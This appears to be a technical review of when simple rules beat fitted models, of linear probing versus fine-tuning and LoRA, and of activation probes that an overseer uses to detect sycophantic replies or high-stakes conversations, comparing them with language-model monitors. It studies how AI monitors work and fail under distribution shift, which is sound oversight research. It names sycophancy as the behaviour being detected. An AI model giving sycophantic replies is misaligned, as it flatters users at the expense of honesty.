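Here the fitted models were more accurate than take-the-best by less than half a percentage point, and more accurate than tallying by about two points. When Şimşek and Buckmann instead added training pairs one at a time, tallying was generally the most accurate method at the start. They also compared the two versions of take-the-best again. The version that ignores dependencies did at least as well as the greedy version at every training size in 57 of the 63 data sets, while the greedy version did at least as well at every size in only four others.

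Which method does better can also change with the number of training cases within a single data set. Parpart, Jones and Love (2018), in *Heuristics as Bayesian inference under extreme priors*, re-analysed house-price data from the 20-environment contest. Take-the-best beat regression with 20 training cases and lost to it with 100.

### Forecasts of the future

Splitting a data set at random puts the same kinds of school or city in both the fitting set and the test set. Forecasting is a harder test because conditions may change between fitting and use.

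The best-known example comes from investing. Harry Markowitz's mean-variance method looks for the mix of assets with the best balance of expected return and risk. It requires estimates of each asset's average return and variance, and of how each pair of assets varies together, which comes to 350 estimates for 25 assets and 1,325 for 50. The 1/N rule needs no estimates because it divides the money equally among N assets.

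*Optimal Versus Naive Diversification* (DeMiguel, Garlappi and Uppal, 2009) compared 1/N with 14 optimizing models on seven data sets. The optimizing models were fitted to a moving window of ten years of data and then used to choose a portfolio for the following month. None was consistently better than 1/N on any of the paper's measures, one of which was the Sharpe ratio, the average return above a risk-free investment divided by its standard deviation. Gigerenzer and Brighton report that 1/N ranked first of the 15 methods on certainty-equivalent return, which adjusts the average return for risk, but fifth on the Sharpe ratio. The results therefore support the claim that no optimizing model reliably beat 1/N, but not the stronger claim that 1/N beat all of them.

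In simulations based on the US stock market, DeMiguel and colleagues estimated that optimization would need about 3,000 months of data to beat 1/N with 25 assets, and about 6,000 months with 50. The second figure, 500 years, has become a popular anecdote, but Collins warns in *The 1/N portfolio versus the optimal strategy* that the research behind it is less clear-cut. Errors in estimated average returns do more damage than errors in covariances, and later researchers turned to portfolios that minimise variance without using average returns. Gelmini and Uberti (2024) replicated the original study in *The Equally Weighted Portfolio Still Remains a Challenging Benchmark* and concluded that 1/N is still hard to beat. Li objects that tests on a few data sets invite selection bias, but the same objection applies to the 13 optimizing rules Li lists that are said to beat 1/N, each based on results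 from its own empirical setting.

The recency rule, which predicts that the next value will equal the latest one, is simpler still. Katsikopoulos and colleagues (2022) tested it against Google Flu Trends, which estimated flu-related doctor visits from search queries. The rule used only the most recent official figure and was more accurate. Fabi and Hagendorff (2022), in *Why we need biased AI*, cite this as evidence that simple rules can also outperform complex ones in machine prediction, especially when the future differs from the past. But the recency rule adapts to change only because new official figures keep arriving, and the overseer with three hundred labelled replies about essays gets no new labels from conversations about diets.

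Gigerenzer and Brighton describe a similar case from retail. Managers often count a customer as inactive after nine months without a purchase, and in one study this cut-off identified inactive customers more accurately than a statistical model of buying behaviour.

Fabi and Hagendorff also mention the forecasting competitions that Spyros Makridakis organises, where they say complex machine learning has shown no clear superiority. It has done better in the newer competitions. The winner of the fourth, in 2018, combined a classical smoothing formula with a neural network, although most entries that used only machine learning did poorly. In the fifth, in 2020, entrants forecast Walmart's sales, and the leading entries used ensembles of decision trees. These learned from thousands of related sales histories at once, so they had far more data than any single history contains.

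### Scoring rules for bail

Simple rules can also summarize what a large data set has shown. Jung, Concannon and colleagues (2017), in *Simple Rules for Complex Decisions*, studied 165,000 cases in which a US judge decided whether to release a defendant before trial or set bail. Their rule adds a score for age to a score for earlier failures to appear in court. A 23-year-old with one earlier failure gets 6 + 6 = 12, and a 35-year-old with two gets 2 + 8 = 10. With a threshold of 10.5, the rule releases the older defendant and sets bail for the younger.

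The judges released 69 per cent of defendants without bail, and 13.3 per cent of all defendants later failed to appear. Jung and colleagues estimate that the two-feature rule would release 84 per cent and raise failures to appear only to 13.6 per cent. This is an estimate because nobody can observe what a defendant held on bail would have done if released. A random forest, which averages many decision trees, used 64 features and did almost exactly as well as the rule.

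The rule matched the forest but did not beat it, so this is not a less-is-more result in the strict sense. The rule's scores came from a regression on tens of thousands of cases, so variance was hardly a problem for either method. On 22 public data sets, the forest did better, with an average AUROC of 0.92, against 0.87 for rules with at most five features and whole-number weights between −3 and 3. Those simple rules did match logistic regression fitted to all the features.

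Jung and colleagues also derive what such a simplification should cost. They assume that the full model's scores follow a normal distribution within each class, with the same variance, and that dropping features and rounding weights adds random noise to the scores. Then

AUROC(simple) = Φ(Φ⁻¹(AUROC(full)) / √(1 + γ))

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution and γ is the variance of the noise divided by the variance of the scores within a class. At γ = 0.1, an AUROC of 0.90 falls to 0.89. At γ = 1 it falls to 0.82, a loss that would matter to most overseers. The formula never gives a gain, because it treats the full model's scores as the truth and leaves out the errors that come from fitting them.

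### Did the choice of environments favour the heuristics?

No method of prediction is best in every environment. *Cognitive success* traces this point to David Hume and to more recent proofs in learning theory. An average over 20 or 63 data sets therefore depends on which data sets are in it.

The data sets show little sign of having been picked to make heuristics look good. Todd and Gigerenzer describe a selection for variety in the number of objects and cues, and Şimşek and Buckmann collected theirs from sources that included textbooks, online repositories and data-mining competitions. However, somebody had already decided which variables were worth recording in each data set, and that helps simple rules. The 20 environments had 7.7 cues on average, most with an obvious connection to the outcome. Jung and colleagues went further and excluded tasks such as image recognition, where the features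 are pixel values, because they wanted problems that a person could learn to solve from the features given. A network's activations are more like pixel values than like variables someone chose to record, such as attendance rates.

Todd and Gigerenzer also argue that heuristics should keep working after moderate changes in the environment, because important cues tend to stay important while minor influences fluctuate. This is plausible, but comparing heuristics with fitted models on random splits of the same data cannot test it.

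### Heuristics as extremely strong priors

Parpart and colleagues accept that heuristics often beat regression, but they argue that discarding data does not in itself help. They attribute the heuristics' success to the assumptions about the world built into them.

The argument uses Bayesian regression, which starts from a prior, a probability distribution over the possible weights, and updates it with the training data. Suppose the sign of each weight is known, and the prior for its size is the positive half of a normal distribution with spread η. If η is very large, the prior has little influence, so the result is close to ordinary regression with the signs fixed. As η approaches zero, the data lose their influence and the expected size of every weight approaches η√(2/π). The weights themselves approach zero, but a choice between two options depends only on the ratios of the weights. The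 ratios of their sizes approach 1, so in the limit the regression makes the same choices as tallying.

Take-the-best needs a different construction, in which the model predicts the outcome once for each cue and the prior penalises any influence of the other cues on that prediction. Without a penalty, every prediction matches that of ordinary regression. If the penalty is infinitely strong, each prediction depends only on its own cue, in proportion to the cue's validity. Following the largest prediction then means following the most valid cue that distinguishes the options.

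Parpart and colleagues tested a continuous range of models between the extremes on the same 20 data sets. A prior of intermediate strength did best on all 20. This is slightly less impressive than it sounds, because they measured accuracy on the test cases across the whole range, and the highest point of such a curve cannot be lower than its ends. An overseer would have to choose the strength without seeing the test cases. Still, if ignoring the data had been the best policy, at least some curves should have peaked at the heuristic end.

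In the same simulations, ordinary regression beat tallying when both methods were given the signs in advance, but heuristics could again beat regression when both had to learn the signs from the training data. Much of the benefit of tallying thus seems to come from avoiding wrong signs, and little from making the weights equal.

Bobadilla-Suarez and colleagues turned the theory into a practical method. They fit a heuristic to the training data, then run a regression that penalises departures from the heuristic's weights, like the ridge penalty towards (1, 1) in the worked example. With 50 training pairs from each of the 20 data sets, the method worked well at every penalty strength, because even an excessive penalty leaves the heuristic, which is a sensible rule. Ordinary ridge regression got worse when the penalty was strong. Shrinking towards a shuffled set of regression weights was not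 robust either, so the target has to be reasonable.

Whether this refutes "less is more" depends on what the phrase means. Parpart and colleagues show that ignoring information is rarely the best possible policy if a suitable prior is available. They do not overturn the finding that a rule that ignores information can beat a general method that uses it, and they reproduce it themselves. Gigerenzer and Brighton even list ridge regression among their examples of useful bias. The Bayesian reply is best read as a refinement, in which a good assumption reduces error and discarding data is a crude way to impose one. It also relies on the assumption that new cases follow the same pattern as the training data. If the pattern changes, the old data can move an intermediate model away from a sound prior.

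*Free Energy Heuristics* (Bogdan, 2026) describes a situation in which stopping early is optimal even for a Bayesian agent. The agent does not know how reliable its evidence is, and it is penalized for becoming more committed to a view of that reliability as it takes in more cues. If extreme degrees of reliability are likely enough, the best policy uses a limited number of cues, and under a further condition it makes the same choices as take-the-best. The result depends on this penalty, so it does not contradict Parpart and colleagues, who count only accuracy. Bogdan also tested a related prediction on seven language models. Longer reasoning lowered accuracy by about 17 percentage points on questions with no reliable way to check an answer, with no such loss on questions that had definite answers. The two weakest models did not show this effect. Reasoning length is only loosely analogous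 to the number of cues, and the experiment did not involve detectors.

### What replaces expert knowledge when the cues are activations

The studies agree fairly well on when a simple rule is likely to beat a fitted model. Gigerenzer and Brighton cite early work in which tallying did well if the cues explained no more than half of the variation in the outcome, there were ten or fewer examples per cue, and the cues correlated with one another. Correlated cues are partly redundant, which makes their separate weights harder to estimate but less important to get right. Take-the-best loses nothing by stopping early if each cue outweighs all later cues combined. Both rules require the direction of each cue, which can come from prior knowledge or from the data.

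An overseer's data are scarce in this sense. Three hundred replies with 4,096 activation entries each give 0.07 examples per predictor, while Dawes's rule of thumb would require about 61,000 to 82,000 replies. Unrestricted regression won't work with so few examples, so the overseer has to make some strong assumption.

Tallying is hard to apply to activations because it requires knowing in advance whether a high value of each cue counts for or against the outcome. Anyone can guess that low attendance goes with dropping out, but not whether the 2,117th entry of an activation will be high or low in a sycophantic reply. In a model like Llama 3, the sign of an entry is arbitrary, because flipping it throughout the network, along with the signs of all the weights that write or read it, would leave every output unchanged. Tallying raw activations with signs chosen beforehand would therefore be meaningless.

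Labels can quickly supply the missing signs for useful cues. Şimşek and Buckmann calculate how often a majority vote among independent training pairs gives the right direction. For a cue that is correct in 80 per cent of pairs, the chance is 80 per cent after one pair and 90 per cent after three. If the overseer's replies form 150 pairs, each with one sycophantic and one honest reply, the chance is about 99 per cent for a cue that is correct in 60 per cent of pairs, but only about 60 per cent for one that is correct in 51 per cent. Most of the wrong signs will therefore be on entries that carry little information, although thousands of them could still add up to a lot of noise. The signs in a difference-in-means vector are set in much this way, and the method, like take-the-best, doesn't estimate how cues depend on one another.

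The model's own training and the person who designs the examples can also partly take the place of Dawes's experts. Training can do this if it has already gathered the evidence about sycophancy into a single direction, which would then act as a dominant cue. The designer does it by choosing which difference between the examples should count. Panickssery and colleagues made that choice when they paired prompts that differed only in the answer letter, much as an admissions officer decides that test scores are worth recording.

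Neither source guarantees that the direction will hold elsewhere. People expect low attendance to predict dropping out even in a town they have never studied, because they have some idea why it does. When a direction comes from three hundred replies about essays, those replies are the only evidence for it.

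## Does leaving pretrained weights alone help on unfamiliar data?

Leaving the pretrained weights alone often helps on unfamiliar data, provided the model already represents what the task needs. The strongest evidence comes from image classifiers. Results on language models are more mixed, and tests from 2026 suggest that the learning rate can matter more than the number of trained parameters.

### Training only the last layer

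Much of the debate goes back to *Fine-Tuning can Distort Pretrained Features and Underperform Out-of-Distribution* (Kumar, Raghunathan and colleagues, 2022), which compared two ways of turning pretrained image networks into classifiers. Both add a new output layer, the head, which takes weighted sums of the network's last activations, or features. Linear probing trains the head and freezes the pretrained weights, so the result is a linear probe on the last layer. Full fine-tuning trains the head and the pretrained weights together.

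Each classifier was then tested on images unlike those it was trained on. In one of the ten tests, it was trained on sketches and tested on photographs, clip art and paintings of the same kinds of object. In another, it learned "bear" from black bears and sloth bears and was tested on brown bears and polar bears. The table gives average accuracy in per cent. The last row shows a two-stage method that fits the head first and then fine-tunes all the weights.

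| Method | In-distribution | Out-of-distribution |
|---|---|---|
| Full fine-tuning | 85.1 | 59.3 |
| Linear probing | 82.9 | 66.2 |
| Linear probing, then full fine-tuning | 85.7 | 68.9 |

Full fine-tuning scored about 2 points higher than linear probing on familiar images and about 7 points lower on unfamiliar ones. The shortfall on unfamiliar images was between 18 and 24 points on the sketch test and two collections of unusual pictures, ImageNet-R and ImageNet-A, but averaged only about 1 point over the other seven tests. Full fine-tuning scored higher on two of those seven, both with test images that closely resembled the training images.

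The training sets had between 20,000 and more than a million images, so a shortage of examples doesn't explain the result, though it did explain many of the cases where simple heuristics did better.

### How fine-tuning can distort features

Kumar and colleagues explain the result with a network of two linear layers,

f(x) = v·Bx

The matrix B turns an input x with d entries into k features, and the head v weights them. A step of gradient descent on the squared error changes B in proportion to

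Σᵢ (yᵢ − v·Bxᵢ) v xᵢᵀ

If an input u is at right angles to every training input xᵢ, then xᵢᵀu is zero and training never changes the features Bu. The head, however, adapts to the features of the training inputs as they change. The network therefore applies the new head to the old features when it processes u.

An example with two inputs and one feature shows the size of the problem. Suppose the true function is y = x₁ + x₂ and pretraining has found exactly the right feature, so B = (1, 1) and the correct head is v = 1. In all the training examples, x₂ happens to be zero. Linear probing finds v = 1 and predicts correctly for every input. Full fine-tuning starts from v = 0 and changes both v and b₁, the first entry of B. It fits the training data perfectly once vb₁ = 1. With very small steps, b₁² − v² keeps its starting value of 1, so training ends at b₁ ≈ 1.27 and v ≈ 0.79. The network then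 predicts x₁ + 0.79x₂, which is correct on the training data but 21 per cent too small when only x₂ is nonzero.

Stopping early would make this worse, because v climbs from 0 to 0.79 and never reaches 1. More examples with x₂ = 0 would not help either. The error arises from where training starts and the path it takes. The labels contain no noise, so this error has a different source from the variance of regression with 20 examples.

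The general theorem needs several assumptions. The truth must be a linear function of k features, and the same function must hold for old and new inputs. The pretrained matrix B₀ must be close to the ideal one, B*. The training inputs must leave more than k of the d directions unused, and the new inputs must extend into those directions. The head must start from zero or random values. Under these conditions, and some mild ones that rule out special angles, the errors on the new inputs satisfy

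error(linear probing) / error(full fine-tuning) → 0 as B₀ → B*

at every stage of fine-tuning. If the pretrained features are slightly wrong, full fine-tuning does better on familiar inputs, because it can correct the features there.

Kumar and colleagues also tested cases where the assumptions fail. With features from an older and weaker pretraining method, full fine-tuning beat linear probing on unfamiliar animals by 71 per cent to 66. Fine-tuning also won, by 92.3 per cent to 82.7, on new images that closely matched the training set. Linear probing therefore seems to need both good features and a large shift to do better. As the theorem predicts, early stopping did not close the gap when fine-tuning was behind. Even with the stopping point and learning rate chosen on the unfamiliar images themselves, fine-tuning averaged 61.3 per cent, against 67.1 for linear probing.

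Direct measurements of the features support the mechanism less strongly. In the animal test, full fine-tuning moved the features of familiar images by an average distance of 0.0188 and those of unfamiliar images by 0.0167. The features of familiar images moved more, as predicted, but in a real network the features of unfamiliar inputs clearly move too.

### Fitting the head first

If a badly initialized head causes the problem, fitting the head before changing the other weights should prevent it. In the small example, v would already be 1 and the training error zero when fine-tuning began, so fine-tuning would change nothing. In the animal test, the two-stage method changed the features nearly 20 times less than ordinary fine-tuning.

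The two-stage method trains the same parameters as full fine-tuning, yet it did almost 10 points better on unfamiliar images. It also beat linear probing. How far training moves the features explains these results better than the number of parameters trained, which cannot account for either.

Tomihari and Sato (2024), in *Understanding Linear Probing then Fine-tuning Language Models from NTK Perspective*, found the same advantage in RoBERTa-base, a small language model by current standards, which they tested on 13 text classification datasets. Fitting the head first again gave better results than ordinary fine-tuning, both in- and out-of-distribution, and changed the features less.

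Their analysis adds a second reason, the size of the head's weights. Early in training, the change in the features is proportional to those weights, but its effect on the output is proportional to their square. So with a large head, a small change in the features is enough to fit the labels. On a dataset about whether one sentence follows from another, linear probing increased the length of the head's weight vector from about 0.8 to 31. Large weights also make the predicted probabilities too extreme, which matters to an overseer who sets a threshold. Dividing the outputs by a constant fitted on validation data largely corrected this.

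Fitting the head first also helped LoRA, whose low-rank updates do not by themselves keep the features in place. On the same dataset, ordinary LoRA training moved the features by a distance of 10.6, compared with 4.6 when the head was fitted first.

### Retraining the last layer against misleading cues

The theorem doesn't cover a cue that stops predicting the label, because it assumes that relation stays the same. Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022) studied that case in *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*. In one of their datasets, the task is to tell waterbirds from landbirds, and the background matches the bird in 95 per cent of the training images. They trained a whole network on such data, discarded its head, and fitted a new one by logistic regression on a smaller set in which every combination of label and cue was equally common. The table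 gives each classifier's accuracy, in per cent, on the combination where it did worst.

| Task | Data | Misleading cue | Original head | New head |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbird or landbird | images | background | 74.9 | 92.9 |
| Blond or not | images | gender | 46.9 | 88.3 |
| How two sentences relate | text | negation words | 65.9 | 74.7 |
| Toxic comment or not | text | mention of a demographic group | 55.6 | 70.1 |

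Average accuracy fell by 0.7 to 4.9 points. The gains were smaller on text than on images. The network used for text was BERT, an early language model.

Training on biased images had evidently not erased the network's information about birds, but the original head gave the background too much weight. A new linear head can also rely on the background if its training data contain the same bias. In a related test with nine kinds of object, Kirichenko and colleagues fitted a new head to ordinary photographs. It was right 92 per cent of the time when the object stood on a black background and 86 per cent when the background came from another picture. Adding training images with mixed backgrounds reduced the problem.

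This suggests collecting some short sycophantic replies and some long honest ones before worrying about which method to use. That works only for cues the overseer has thought of. Le, Schlötterer and Seifert (2023) applied the technique to medical data in *Is Last Layer Re-Training Truly Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations?* and found that it can help the worst-performing group but remains susceptible to misleading cues.

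### Does LoRA preserve more than full fine-tuning?

An overseer who fine-tunes a model to classify replies usually adds a new head, so the distortion argument applies. But a model fine-tuned to write honest replies keeps its existing output layer. The theorem's lower bound on the error of fine-tuning falls to zero as the starting head approaches the right one, so the theorem gives little reason to expect the same distortion in this case.

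Such training can still make a model forget, or lose abilities that the training examples do not use. Most comparisons of LoRA with full fine-tuning measure forgetting, which is only indirect evidence about unfamiliar inputs, because a model could keep all its general knowledge and still have learned to be honest only about essays.

In *LoRA Learns Less and Forgets Less*, Biderman, Portes and colleagues (2024) trained Llama-2-7B on programming and on mathematics. After four passes through a set of programming questions and answers, LoRA of rank 64 solved 42 per cent of test problems, while full fine-tuning reached 50 per cent at its best. Full fine-tuning lowered average accuracy on unrelated tests of common sense and school science to 41 per cent, compared with 51 per cent for the rank-64 LoRA. At rank 256, LoRA learned programming as well as full fine-tuning and still forgot less, but in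 mathematics full fine-tuning gave a slightly better trade-off between learning and forgetting. *LoRA vs Full Fine-tuning* found that LoRA could forget less even at equal accuracy on the new task, but that some choices of learning rate and scaling factor made it forget more.

 

The two methods also change the weights differently. *LoRA vs Full Fine-tuning* (2024) found that LoRA introduced strong new directions into the weight matrices, while full fine-tuning did not.

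Liu, Wang and Zhang (2026), in *Optimizer-Model Consistency*, attribute much of the disagreement to the learning rate, which sets the size of each training step. Biderman and colleagues had used the rate at which each method learned the new task best. Liu and colleagues kept the results from every rate they tried, on GPT-2-small and Llama-2-7B. For any LoRA model, they could find a fully fine-tuned model that had forgotten less and learned at least as much, provided that fine-tuning used the same optimizer (the algorithm that turns gradients into updates) as pretraining. On GPT-2, higher LoRA ranks generally gave a better trade-off than lower ones, the opposite of what we would expect if training fewer parameters protected a model.

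*Tune for Retention, Not Just Gain* (Joshi, Srebro and Malach, 2026) did not test LoRA, but it shows how much training settings matter. When the researchers taught Qwen2.5-7B to use software tools, a lower learning rate and smaller batches reduced its score on the new task by 1 point but preserved 9 points on older abilities. The usual practice of choosing settings by performance on the new task can miss this. On science questions, that practice gained 2.2 points on the new task but lost a further 7.1 points on older abilities. How far the weights had moved did not predict which runs would forget badly, so an overseer has to test the older abilities directly. Testing three of them (general knowledge, mathematics and refusing harmful requests) led to the same choice of settings as testing all nine.

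Other recent tests on language models point in different directions:

- In *Low-Rank Adaptation Reduces Catastrophic Forgetting in Sequential Transformer Encoder Fine-Tuning* (2026), BERT learned several text tasks in turn. Forgetting averaged 19.9 per cent with full fine-tuning and 0.6 per cent with LoRA, but full fine-tuning still had the higher final accuracy, 64.5 per cent against 59.5.
- *Teaching LLMs Brazilian Healthcare* (2026) reports the opposite for clinical guidelines. LoRA lost 6.0 points on unrelated benchmarks, full fine-tuning lost 4.7, and LoRA also learned less.
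- *Conditions for Catastrophic Forgetting in Multilingual Translation* (2025) found about equal forgetting, perhaps because the models could already translate well and needed to change little.
- In *Mitigating Forgetting in Low Rank Adaptation* (2025), adding a penalty to LoRA training preserved 4 more points of accuracy on old tasks and cost 0.8 points on the new one, so plain LoRA had not fully protected the old abilities.
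- *Are Parameter-Efficient Fine-tuning Methods Really Different?* (2026) compared LoRA with five other methods that train few parameters, on language and image models. LoRA forgot least in 9 of 12 settings.

LoRA may therefore be a convenient way to limit forgetting, but a careful choice of learning rate can often achieve as much.

A low rank also does little to limit what a LoRA can learn from a few hundred examples. Thinking Machines' *LoRA Without Regret* (2025) found that LoRA matches full fine-tuning until the data exceed its capacity, and it cites an estimate that networks can store about 2 bits per parameter. A rank-1 LoRA on every weight matrix of Llama-3.1-8B has about 3 million parameters, enough for 6 million bits. At roughly 1 bit per token, three hundred replies of 200 tokens contain at most about 60,000 bits, so the LoRA has a hundred times the capacity it would need to memorise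 them. By the same estimate, a steering vector of 4,096 numbers could hold only about 8,000 bits. These figures are rough because the estimate comes from long training on synthetic data.

### When frozen features are not enough

Freezing pretrained weights fails most clearly when the model lacks a feature that the task requires. *Two-Timescale Fine-tuning Provably Learns New Features for Two-Layer ReLU Networks* (Boursier and Flammarion, 2026) describes an artificial task with 21 features, 20 of which the model had learned in pretraining. Linear probing, which keeps the pretrained weights frozen, could not reduce the test error below a certain level. Full fine-tuning fitted the training data almost perfectly but distorted the 20 existing features. Fitting the head first only delayed the distortion. The head had learned to compensate for the missing feature, so it had to change again once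 the network began to learn that feature.

Two gentler methods learned the new feature and kept the old ones. One trained the inner layer much more slowly than the head, and the other penalised the inner weights for moving away from their pretrained values. Boursier and Flammarion prove that, for an idealised version of the first method, the number of examples required grows with the input dimension but not with the number of features already learned. On real animal images, however, Kumar and colleagues found that fitting the head first worked better than either using a penalty or training the head faster than the inner layers. The best method probably depends on how many of the features the task needs are missing from the pretrained model.

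Leaving pretrained weights alone can work poorly on specialised images. In *Adaptation of Foundation Models for Medical Image Analysis* (2025), linear probing had the lowest validation AUC of all the strategies tested, at 0.595, which is not far above the 0.5 expected from guessing.

A restricted update such as LoRA can also learn too little when a task is new and demanding. When Biderman and colleagues trained Llama-2-7B on 20 billion tokens of Python code, the best LoRA model solved 22 per cent of the test problems, while the fully fine-tuned model solved 26 per cent. The gap widened as the training data grew. This limit is unlikely to matter to an overseer with three hundred replies about a behaviour the model already displays.

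A feature can be present but not linearly readable in a way that carries over to new data, which is harder to notice. Kirichenko and colleagues paired an easy cue with a much harder feature in one set of artificial images. A new linear head could not recover the harder feature well when the cue predicted the label perfectly in training, but it could when the cue was right only 99 per cent of the time.

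*Is a Linear Probe Evidence of a Linear Representation?* (2026), a study of vision models, points out that a linear probe can succeed on any sufficiently rich set of features, even random ones. It can score well on familiar data whether the property it detects dominates the representation as a few straight directions or is one linear trace within a much larger curved structure. The paper uses accuracy on shifted data as one of three tests to tell these cases apart.

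## Do simple probes hold up against larger monitors when the data change?

Simple probes often rank unfamiliar conversations about as well as a medium-sized language model, using a tiny fraction of the compute. The best language models still catch more when false alarms have to be rare, and probes can fail almost completely on kinds of input missing from their training data. A probe's training examples and its method of combining scores across tokens usually matter more than its number of parameters.

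### What difference-in-means leaves out

In one idealised case, statistics gives the best direction for a linear probe exactly. Suppose the activations of sycophantic and honest replies each follow a normal distribution, with different means μ⁺ and μ⁻ but the same covariance matrix Σ. The log of the ratio of the two densities at an activation h is then

(μ⁺ − μ⁻)ᵀΣ⁻¹h + constant

No score can rank replies better than this ratio, so the best direction is Σ⁻¹(μ⁺ − μ⁻). Marks and Tegmark prove that logistic regression finds the same direction given unlimited data of this kind.

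Difference-in-means drops Σ⁻¹, so it doesn't need to estimate the covariance matrix Σ, which has 8,390,656 distinct entries at d = 4,096. Tallying similarly avoids estimating the weights of its cues. An overseer with three hundred replies could not use the full formula as it stands, because a covariance matrix computed from so few replies has no inverse. Logistic regression never computes Σ, but it has to learn the same correction from those replies.

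A small example shows what the correction is worth. Write δ for μ⁺ − μ⁻. For any direction w,

AUROC = Φ(w·δ / √(2wᵀΣw))

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. Let one entry of the activation be higher by 1 in sycophantic replies, and let a second entry have the same mean in both groups. Both have a variance of 1, and within each group their correlation is 0.8. The second entry carries no information about sycophancy by itself, but subtracting some of it cancels noise in the first. The best direction is therefore (1, −0.8), while difference-in-means gives (1, 0). The table shows what happens if the correlation is different in the new data.

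| Correlation in the new data | AUROC with Σ⁻¹ from training | AUROC of difference-in-means |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8, as in training | 0.88 | 0.76 |
| 0 | 0.71 | 0.76 |
| −0.8 | 0.66 | 0.76 |

The correction helps a lot while the correlation lasts but does harm once the correlation disappears. Difference-in-means is safe here only because the shift affects correlations. It does not protect against a cue such as reply length, whose average may differ between the two groups.

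*Comparing Linear Probes with Mahalanobis Cosine Similarity* (2026) provides evidence that Σ, the covariance of the new data, matters for transfer in real models. It compares probes across pairs of datasets, drawn from 24 on truthfulness, gender and general text classification. One dataset in each pair serves as the new data, and the paper measures the similarity between the directions of probes trained on the two datasets, weighted by Σ. The AUROC of the transferred probe was almost a linear function of this similarity. An overseer can't use the measure to predict transfer in advance, because it requires labels from the new data.

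### How the estimators transfer

Marks and Tegmark trained probes on one set of true and false statements and tested them on other sets. In LLaMA-2-7B, difference-in-means was less accurate than logistic regression. In the 13B and 70B models the two methods were about equally accurate, and probes of either kind trained on number comparisons correctly classified more than 95 per cent of statements about Spanish words. Adding the opposite of each training statement also improved transfer. Difference-in-means did better than logistic regression when Marks and Tegmark used the probes' directions to change a model's answers. In the 13B model, adding the difference-in-means direction learned from statements about cities moved the model's answers about false Spanish translations 77 per cent of the way to its answers about true ones, compared with 13 per cent for the logistic regression direction.

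Such results are hard to interpret because sets of statements differ in several ways at once. Mishra, Abu-Hanna and Calixto (2026), in *Investigating Linear Probe Robustness to Linguistic Register, Medical Specialty, and Corpus Shifts*, changed one thing at a time. They trained probes on four models of 2 to 8 billion parameters to tell correct from incorrect answers to 400 medical exam questions in textbook prose. On new questions in the same style, logistic regression had an average AUROC of 0.775. The table gives its average drop in AUROC after each change.

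| What changed | Loss of AUROC |
|---|---|
| Medical specialty | 0.03 |
| Writing style | 0.10 |
| Exam (MMLU-medical) | 0.12 |
| Exam (MedMCQA) | 0.21 |

Difference-in-means lost slightly less than logistic regression when the style changed (0.075 against 0.095). On clinical shorthand, the style furthest from the training data, it did better in all four models, by 0.07 on average. Mishra and colleagues attribute this difference to the ridge penalty in their logistic regression. That seems unlikely, because a stronger penalty moves the direction towards difference-in-means. Logistic regression's fit to the textbook examples is a more plausible cause. Replacing the probe's linear function with a small neural network gained 0.04 on average, but most of the gains were within the margin of error.

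None of this explains the loss of 0.21 on MedMCQA. Rewriting MedMCQA's questions in the style of the training exam made no difference, so Mishra and colleagues suspect the cause is how its wrong answers were written. A more basic obstacle is that truthfulness probes trained on different tasks can point in directions at right angles to each other, as *The Geometries of Truth Are Orthogonal Across Tasks* (2025) reports. When that happens, no estimator can find the direction for one task from examples of the other.

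Ignoring Σ can also hurt performance on familiar data. *Geometric Evolution Maps* (2026) compared estimators using 400 training examples and activations with 2,048 to 2,560 entries. Discriminant analysis, which includes Σ⁻¹, beat difference-in-means by 0.002 AUROC in 54 easy cases and by 0.117 in 22 hard ones. In the hard cases, a linear probe could detect the concept, but the difference between the averages did not point to it. An overseer should therefore try both estimators, although difference-in-means is a strong default and was among the best detectors on the AxBench benchmark.

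### High-stakes conversations

*Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes* (McKenzie, Pawar et al., 2025) compares probes with larger monitors at detecting conversations in which a model's output could have serious consequences, such as requests for medical or investment advice. Unlike deception, high stakes are usually visible in the text, so the comparison is fair to monitors that only read the conversation.

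GPT-4o wrote the training conversations, and the researchers removed those whose label could be guessed from a few words. The probes read activations from one layer of Llama-3.3-70B. The six test sets were quite unlike the training data and included medical records, dialogues between doctors and patients, posts about mental health, and requests to use software tools. The researchers compared the probes with language models that were either prompted or fine-tuned on the same synthetic conversations.

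The best probes had a mean AUROC above 0.91. They outperformed the 1-billion-parameter models, Gemma-3-12B (both prompted and fine-tuned), and a prompted Llama-3.1-8B. They did worse than a fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B and prompted versions of Gemma-3-27B and Llama-3.3-70B. The probes needed about a million times less computation than monitors of similar accuracy, because they used activations the monitored model had already computed.

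A probe with a few thousand parameters generalised better than a fully fine-tuned Gemma model with 12 billion, which is consistent with the hypothesis about capacity. But an 8-billion-parameter model fine-tuned on the same examples was a better monitor than the probe. McKenzie and colleagues think that poor training settings may explain Gemma's result. The fine-tuned models' performance also varied a lot between training runs that differed only in their random seed.

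The probes differed in how they combined information from a conversation's tokens. The simplest took a plain average over the tokens, while an attention probe learned a second vector that determined each token's weight. The averaging probe was best when there was little training data. The attention probe overtook it as the data grew, but its lead remained small. The bias-variance tradeoff predicts this pattern.

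Adding labelled examples from the new setting helped more than switching between these probes. As few as 32 labelled conversations from a test domain improved the probes, and with more, the probes outperformed the prompted Llama-3.3-70B. McKenzie and colleagues did not give the fine-tuned language models the same extra examples, so those models might have improved as much. Still, an overseer who can label 32 conversations from the new setting should probably do that before comparing probes.

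The results may somewhat overstate how well every monitor performs. GPT-4o labelled both the training and test conversations, and the researchers discarded those it marked as ambiguous. A deployed monitor would have to score ambiguous conversations too.

### How many alarms would be real?

At a threshold that flagged 1 per cent of harmless conversations, the best probe caught 43 per cent of the high-stakes ones and the best language model caught 55 per cent. Half the test conversations were high-stakes. If only one in 1,000 were high-stakes in actual use, a million conversations would give these results.

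| | Best probe | Best language model |
|---|---|---|
| High-stakes conversations caught | 430 | 550 |
| High-stakes conversations missed | 570 | 450 |
| False alarms | 9,990 | 9,990 |
| Share of alarms that are real | 4.1% | 5.2% |

The language model catches 120 more cases, but about 19 in 20 of its alarms are false too. Neither monitor should block users without a further check. If the probe still caught 430 cases, it could raise only 430 false alarms for half of its alarms to be real, a false positive rate of 0.043 per cent. But raising the threshold that far would also make it catch fewer cases.

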